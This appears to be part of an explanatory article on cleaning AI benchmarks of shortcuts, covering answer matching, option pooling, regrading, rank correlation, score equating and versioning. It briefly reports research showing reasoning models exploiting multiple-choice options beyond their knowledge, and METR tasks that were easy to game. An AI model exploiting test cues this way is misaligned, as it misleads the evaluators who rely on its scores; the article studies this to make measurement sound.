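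Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing can remove real knowledge. People are usually happy when they receive a gift, and readers assume this unless the text indicates otherwise. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would teach a model to ignore this. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and let models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. As an example of insufficient context, they gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The classifier rated it positive with 99.99% confidence, though the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant.

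Their first objection is weaker for test sets than for training sets. A model that learned English elsewhere can label "not bad" correctly even in a test where every word is balanced, and Niven and Kao's mirrored items show that a balanced test can still be answerable. The point about defaults does apply to test sets, because if an item says only that Maya opened a gift, "happy" is a reasonable guess, and labelling half of such items "unhappy" would penalise models for making it.

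Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label. Gardner and colleagues treat these as one question. If reviewers like pizza, for example, "pizza" may predict a positive review, as "amazing" does. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" leaves the label positive, so "pizza" is a shortcut. Changing it to "The pizza was greasy" makes the label negative, so "amazing" is part of the evidence.

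A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose a review's label depends on a verb, "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective, such as "good" or "bad". If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein shows that in a simple model like this, every word is uninformative only under this exact balance, which real text almost never has. Eisenstein concludes that someone who understands the task has to decide which correlations are a problem.

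Eisenstein's distinction is the most useful of the three for cleaning a benchmark. Laughter after a line doesn't make it sarcastic, and the length of an option doesn't make it right, so a maintainer can remove those cues without changing the correct answer. But removing "not" from a true answer in TruthfulQA usually makes it false. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like negation, which help determine the label but predict it too strongly, are more common in language tasks than cues like laughter or length. If so, a maintainer often can't remove the cue and can at best make it less predictive.

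### Changing the format

Answer matching is Chandak and colleagues' name for hiding the options and having a second model check the answer against a reference. In their test on hard maths problems from the MATH dataset, they graded answers by Qwen2.5-7B and measured each method's agreement with a checking program by Scott's pi:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each method counts an answer as correct. Answer matching scored 0.97 with a matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters, while multiple choice scored 0.26. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 when it judged answers with the reference answer and 0.72 when it judged them without it.

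In another variant, the model had to judge each option separately as true or false. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the variant's pi was only 0.43. The two methods often differed on which problems the model could solve.

On GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, models lost more than 20 points when they had to write their own answers, and the best model scored about 60%. Losing the chance to guess could explain about half of that drop. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without seeing the options, and guesses at random among four options on the rest, would score 70% on the multiple-choice version.

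Answer matching has its own problems. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, and others have several right answers. Removing both kinds cut the datasets by more than half and left relatively few questions on subjects such as law, history and psychology. A model might also get credit for giving a vague answer or listing several, and Chandak and colleagues didn't test how easily a model could exploit this. Tasks such as translation or writing proofs usually have no single reference answer to match.

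### Pooling the options

Eltahir and colleagues keep the options but make them harder to eliminate. They take several questions about the same passage, image or topic, combine all the options in one list, and have the model assign one to each question. With N questions and M options in the list, the chance of guessing every answer is

(M − N)! / M!

Pooling the answer options of five four-option questions lowers the chance of guessing all five correctly from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million. On QuALITY, a test with long passages, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 70.4% to 46.7%. On MMMU-Pro, one model fell from fourth to last among nine models.

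Eltahir and colleagues call the lost points "elimination credit" because a model can no longer succeed just by ruling out three options. Fewer lucky guesses could account for about a third of Qwen2.5-7B's loss. The longer prompt doesn't seem to cause the loss. When the researchers replaced the wrong options in the pool with right answers to unrelated questions, five models averaged 84.2%, more than the 75.8% they scored on ordinary multiple choice.

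Pooling makes a test harder, but it doesn't seem to make the passage or image more necessary. Without the passage, models lost 56% of their accuracy on ordinary QuALITY questions and 49% on pooled ones. Pooling also reduced the share lost on two of the three other benchmarks tested and left it about the same on the third. This could happen if the right answers share some feature, such as greater length, that a model can still use to narrow down the pool.

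The new format can also introduce errors, since an option written for one question may fit another. Three screening models checked the QuALITY pools, and at least two of them flagged such an option for 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). The method needs several questions on the same subject, and larger groups make prompts longer, so scores may partly reflect how well a model handles long text.

### Adding "none of the above"

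An option such as "none of the above" makes elimination riskier, because the right answer may not be on the list. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher if they saw the options before reasoning than if they had to produce an answer without them. Some of that gap comes from guessing, so Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

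E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

where A is accuracy with the options, F is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without, E is 0.20, which means 20 points more than knowledge plus guessing would explain. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, generally had a higher E than other models. Part of it may be a grading effect, because a program marked the free answers and could have rejected some correct ones in an unexpected form.

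When models saw only the options, reasoning models outscored the others by 12.6 points. Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was the right answer to one question in four. The lead shrank to 5.3 points. But with the question hidden, reasoning models chose the new option too often, 55.8% of the time, apparently because many of them treated the question as a trick. When the question was visible, the opposite error occurred, and DeepSeek R1 70B chose the new option in only 58% of the cases where it was correct.

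The wording of a test also affects its results. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five right answers from each QuALITY pool and told models to write "none" where no option fitted. Qwen3-32B still gave an answer to 99% of the questions whose right answer was gone. When the questions appeared separately with "none of these" as an option, that share fell to 52%, but the model also wrongly chose "none of these" for 11% of the questions whose right answer was still there. A score on such a test therefore depends partly on how readily a model declines to answer.

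Making the wrong options harder did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. Most models exploited MMLU-Pro's options less than MMLU's, but two Mistral models exploited them more. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice performance was still a good predictor of free-response performance if models finished reasoning before seeing the options and then replied with a single letter. This doesn't work for most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when the options appear.

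## How can results on a cleaned benchmark be compared with earlier ones?

The most reliable way to compare results is to score the same models on both versions of the benchmark, either by regrading their existing answers or by running them again. If neither is possible, a statistical conversion can give a rough estimate, but it can be far off for a model that relied on the removed shortcut.

### What stops being comparable

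Revising a benchmark can change scores a lot even if it affects few items. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, corrected a benchmark that tests AI agents on office tasks such as sending emails and booking meetings. The corrections affected about 14% of its 690 tasks. GPT-4 scored 43% in the original 2024 paper. When Styles and Miller ran it again, it scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. The best model in 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 97.7% on the corrected version. Comparing the published 43% with the 97.7% would credit newer models with about 14 points that come from changes to the benchmark and to how the researchers ran GPT-4. Removing a shortcut usually lowers scores, so a similar comparison would usually understate progress.

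Trends over time can change too. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Some of the old tasks were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
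|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' estimated horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new doubling time is within the old estimate's margin of error, but METR points out that this margin allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks. Changes to the analysis can also affect the estimates. In a later post, METR (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

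Human baselines and risk thresholds also apply only to the version of a benchmark they were set on. People scored 88% on SNLI and 78% after AFLite had filtered it, so a score of 80% is below human level on the original and above it on the filtered set. Similarly, if a developer classified models as low-risk when they scored below 45% on WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model would qualify on the cleaned test but not on the full one.

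### Regrading saved answers

If the cleaned version is a subset of the original and the models answered each item separately, nobody needs to run the models again. Once the maintainer publishes a manifest, a list of the remaining items' identifiers, anyone with a model's answers to individual items can recalculate its score. Namjoo and colleagues released a manifest for TruthfulQA-476, their cleaned version of the two-option TruthfulQA, along with the answers of the models they tested.

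A model's average score on the original benchmark is a poor substitute for its answers to individual questions, because the average doesn't show which ones it got right. For example, a model that scored 70% on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs got 553 right and 237 wrong. Its score on the 476 pairs that remain after 314 were deleted could be anywhere from 50%, if it got every deleted pair right, to 100%, if all its mistakes were on deleted pairs.

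Saved answers are also enough when the maintainer corrects only the labels or the grading program. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, did this for 96 tax questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The grading program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and marked it wrong. Fixing this and a related error with answers of zero raised Haiku 5.5 from 8 right answers to 91, Gemma 4 31B from 8 to 88 and GPT-6 Luna from 9 to 87. Luna dropped from first place to last, though the new gaps are too small to establish which model is best.

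A regraded score also depends on how many items it covers. On another benchmark, ConditionalQA, the official program skipped any question for which a model had no usable answer. Gemma had usable answers to only 232 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58.0% to 47.2% when Xiao and Cai counted the missing answers as zero. Haiku had answered all 285 and stayed at 58.6%. The two models had looked almost equal because the program averaged each model's score over a different set of questions.

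Regrading can correct rankings, but it can also introduce errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, regraded saved conversations from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. One set of fixes, which the maintainers had announced, reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the regrading program misread the format of four older files and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed them as normal results. Regrading a few files whose scores should stay the same, and checking that they do, would catch an error like this.

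Researchers can also use the saved records to correct an unfair comparison. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on airline customer-service tasks. Liu found that only about half of the general agent's conversations had been graded and that the leaderboard had stored the rest as failures. Grading all of them raised the general agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

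### Running old models again

When a maintainer rewrites questions, replaces wrong options or trims clips, the models' old answers no longer apply. With MUStARD++R, for example, a system that heard the laughter might have answered differently without it. The models have to be run again, which is not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others had gone offline, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the testing software. METR also skipped models that were well behind the best when they came out.

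METR extended the trend back to 2019 by joining its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before the revision. The three earliest points are identical in both trends and strongly influence the slope, so this match is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems.

Test conditions, as well as items, can change between an old run and a new one. When METR changed its tasks, it also switched testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall changes. Styles and Miller avoided this problem by running GPT-4 in the same way on both versions of WorkBench. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends this as a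 general practice, with maintainers running a common set of models on both versions and using matching tasks where possible.

### Comparing rankings

Once several models have scores on both versions, Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings are:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank A, B, C, D on the old version and B, A, C, D on the new one, A and B have each moved one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

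Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 models on TruthfulQA-476 and on the full set, and the rank correlation (ρ) between the two was 0.915. Because any smaller set of questions ranks models slightly differently by chance, they also drew 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. These averaged 0.961, and about 8% of them agreed with the full set less than the cleaned version did. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models change order, was 0.827 for the cleaned version and 0.910 for the random subsets. These values imply that about eight of the 91 pairs of models changed order after cleaning, compared with about four in a typical random subset. Cleaning may have reordered the models a little more than chance would, but the evidence is weak, especially as another ten random subsets had an average ρ of only 0.945.

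The two rankings are also more likely to agree because the 476 pairs are part of the 790. A stricter test would compare the ranking on the 476 pairs with the ranking on the 314 deleted ones. All 14 models are open-weight and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

If some models relied on negation more than others, removing the cue should change their order, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, so perfect agreement between the two rankings isn't the goal. A rank correlation of 1 could mean that no model gained an unfair advantage, that all of them gained about equally, or that the cleaning removed hardly any of the cue. The correlation would also be 1 if every model's score fell by 30 points, because it depends only on the models' order.

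*MMBench-Live* (2026), a regularly updated test of vision models, found that the original and updated versions ranked models similarly overall, and took this as a sign of consistency. That is reasonable when an update is meant to measure the same abilities with new items. When an update removes a shortcut, the models whose ranks changed are more informative. If a model fell in the ranking because it had used the shortcut, it should have done unusually well on the items that contained it, compared with equally easy items that didn't. Changing the format can also reorder models, as Chandak and colleagues found when models had to write their own answers.

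### Converting old scores

Exam boards have long faced a similar problem, because each year's exam is slightly easier or harder than the last. Equating adjusts scores so that they keep the same meaning across editions. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) describes it as essential for such programmes and warns that an error in the conversion can affect every test-taker's score. Score linking is the broader term for converting results from one test to the scale of another.

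Suppose ten models have run on both versions of a benchmark. They average 74% on the old version, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 61% on the cleaned one, with a standard deviation of 10. Linear linking converts an old score to the new score that is the same number of standard deviations from the average:

new = 61 + (10/8) × (old − 74)

An old score of 82 is one standard deviation above the old average, so it converts to 71, which is one standard deviation above the new average. Subtracting only the 13-point fall in the average would ignore the wider spread of the new scores and give 69. The formula is most trustworthy within the range of the ten models' scores. Outside that range it can give impossible results, such as converting an old score of 20 to −6.5.

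The conversion assumes that a model gained about as much from the removed cue as the ten models with similar scores did. Suppose a withdrawn model scored 82 but gained 8 more points from the cue than those ten models did. Without those extra points it would have scored 74, which converts to 61, so its converted score of 71 is 10 points too high. The converted score would be too low for a model that ignored the cue.

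*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) gives a general way to detect when two tests aren't interchangeable. A true equating formula should be the same for every group of test-takers, but it may differ between groups if the tests aren't interchangeable. A maintainer could fit one line converting between old and new scores for models that relied on the shortcut, and another for models that didn't. If the lines differ, a single conversion will be wrong for at least one group. They are likely to differ whenever the shortcut mattered, because cleaning was meant to change what the benchmark measures.

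Conversions between real benchmarks have been imprecise. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to seven models' old and new METR horizons on a logarithmic scale. The slope would be 1 if the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, but it was 1.206, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old version would differ by a factor of 2.3 on the new one.

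Six models were scored on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Whether MMLU-Pro changed the gaps between models therefore depends on the scale used. Costa calculates that comparisons with so few models can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models. Choosing models from across the old score range would help more than adding several with similar scores.

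### Anchor items

Exam boards can also link two editions of an exam by including some of the same questions in both. In a benchmark, these anchor items are especially useful for comparisons with models that can no longer be run. If a withdrawn model got 70 of 100 unchanged items right and a new model gets 80, the difference can't come from changes to the rest of the benchmark.

Item response theory makes it possible to use the other items too. In a common version, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe before adding further terms, the chance of a right answer is

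P(right) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the same function as in AlpacaEval's length correction, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, it is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. As *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains, analysts keep a and b fixed for the anchor items across versions, which puts models that took different versions on the same ability scale. Sets of items can also be linked through the models that answer them. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, which lets the researchers adjust separate sets of items to a common scale.

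If anchor items contain the old cue, the shortcut also affects the new comparison. Namjoo and colleagues checked 95 usable TruthfulQA pairs from tinyBenchmarks, which used item response theory to choose a small set of items that predicts a model's score on the full benchmark. Their six wording features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70 on these pairs, about the same as on the full set (0.71) and on random sets of 100. This is expected, because a sample that reproduces the full score also reproduces whatever inflates it.

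Only 51 of the 95 pairs are in TruthfulQA-476. The AUC on those 51 is 0.48, with a margin of error from 0.39 to 0.59, but the cleaning had selected pairs to lower the AUC. The 51 pairs would be safer anchors than the full 95, though they are few for comparing models precisely.

A single ability score also implies that models rank in the same order on every test, apart from chance. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which combines scores from many tests in a similar way, offers an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts different benchmarks on one scale to track progress over longer periods. Such a scale is useful for broad trends but much less suitable for estimating how one model would have scored without a shortcut, because skill at using the shortcut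 is a second ability that the single score leaves out.

### Version numbers and old versions

Evaluation software increasingly records which version of a benchmark produced a score. The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program, tells contributors to raise a task's version number after any breaking change and document the change. *Task Versioning* describes a more detailed scheme for Inspect Evals, a collection of over 200 tasks. In a version such as 3-D, the number goes up whenever the same model might score differently, for instance after a change to the data, the prompt or the grading. The letter changes when old commands for running the task might stop working. Users can install an older version to repeat an earlier test.

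A version number is a warning, but it doesn't show how much scores have changed. It also helps only if people quote it along with the score. Some benchmarks therefore record more:

- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, publishes a hash for every task, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Its maintainers issue corrections as a new release, leave the old one untouched, and advise comparing results only within a release.
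- *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for protecting power grids, gives a new version number only to the parts that changed, so results on the other parts stay valid.
- *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes separate versions for the task, the data, the model and the code. The model needs one because its behaviour can change between releases.
- *ROSE* (2026), which uses a language model to grade database queries, adds the grading model and its release month to each score. Old scores stay available under their original tag.

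Publishing both old and new results is also becoming more common. METR put the old and new horizons in one table, and its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still offers the old estimates. Liu reports that τ²-bench keeps results from versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs, with a warning that they aren't comparable.

None of this stops people from using an older version, as they did with the leaky knowledge graphs and still do with the original VSI-Bench. Faults also spread when someone builds a new benchmark from an old one, and corrections to the old one don't carry over. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied labels from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from MMLU-Pro without checking them, and so repeated their mistakes.

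### Keeping or replacing a flawed benchmark

A flawed benchmark can still be worth keeping because it may hold the only results for models that no longer run. If a shortcut helps all models about equally, their ranking is still informative, and Balepur and Rudinger found that the ranking changed little when they made the answer options useless without the question. Replacing a benchmark can also add faults, as MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag did while removing others. A benchmark that changes every few months also never builds up a long record of comparable results.

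The main argument for replacing the old benchmark is that a shortcut's effect on scores may change from one model to the next. In Ovcharov's legal exam, GPT-5.6 could pick many right answers without seeing the question, and older models could not. If newer models exploit a cue better, or developers train on data that contains it, some of the improvement on the old benchmark comes from better use of the cue. Comparing old and new scores on that benchmark is then misleading, because they don't measure the same thing. Replacement is also more urgent when a decision depends on the score itself, such as whether a model has too much knowledge about biological weapons. METR accepted a slightly different trend because it considered the new tasks better overall.

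The best compromise is usually to freeze the old version, run a varied group of models on both versions, and use the cleaned one for new claims. The old version remains useful for questions about past results. Someone has to keep running models on both, though, and organisations may disagree about when to stop. For example, OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores, while Epoch AI still does. There is little reason to keep reporting scores on the old version of a benchmark like the question-answering part of HaluEval, where guessing from answer length alone is correct over 90% of the time.

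### What a re-release should publish

- A new version number, with a list of what changed and why.
- A manifest of every item kept, edited or deleted, with hashes, and an unchanged copy of the old version.
- Each tested model's answers to individual items, with the exact versions of the model and the grading program.
- Old and new scores for the same models, run in the same way, with the number of items behind each score.
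- The rank correlation between the versions, the same figure for random subsets of equal size, and the names of the models that moved most.
- A new human baseline, and a review of any threshold set on the old scale.
- For any conversion formula, the models used to fit it, its margin of error, and a check on models that relied on the cue.
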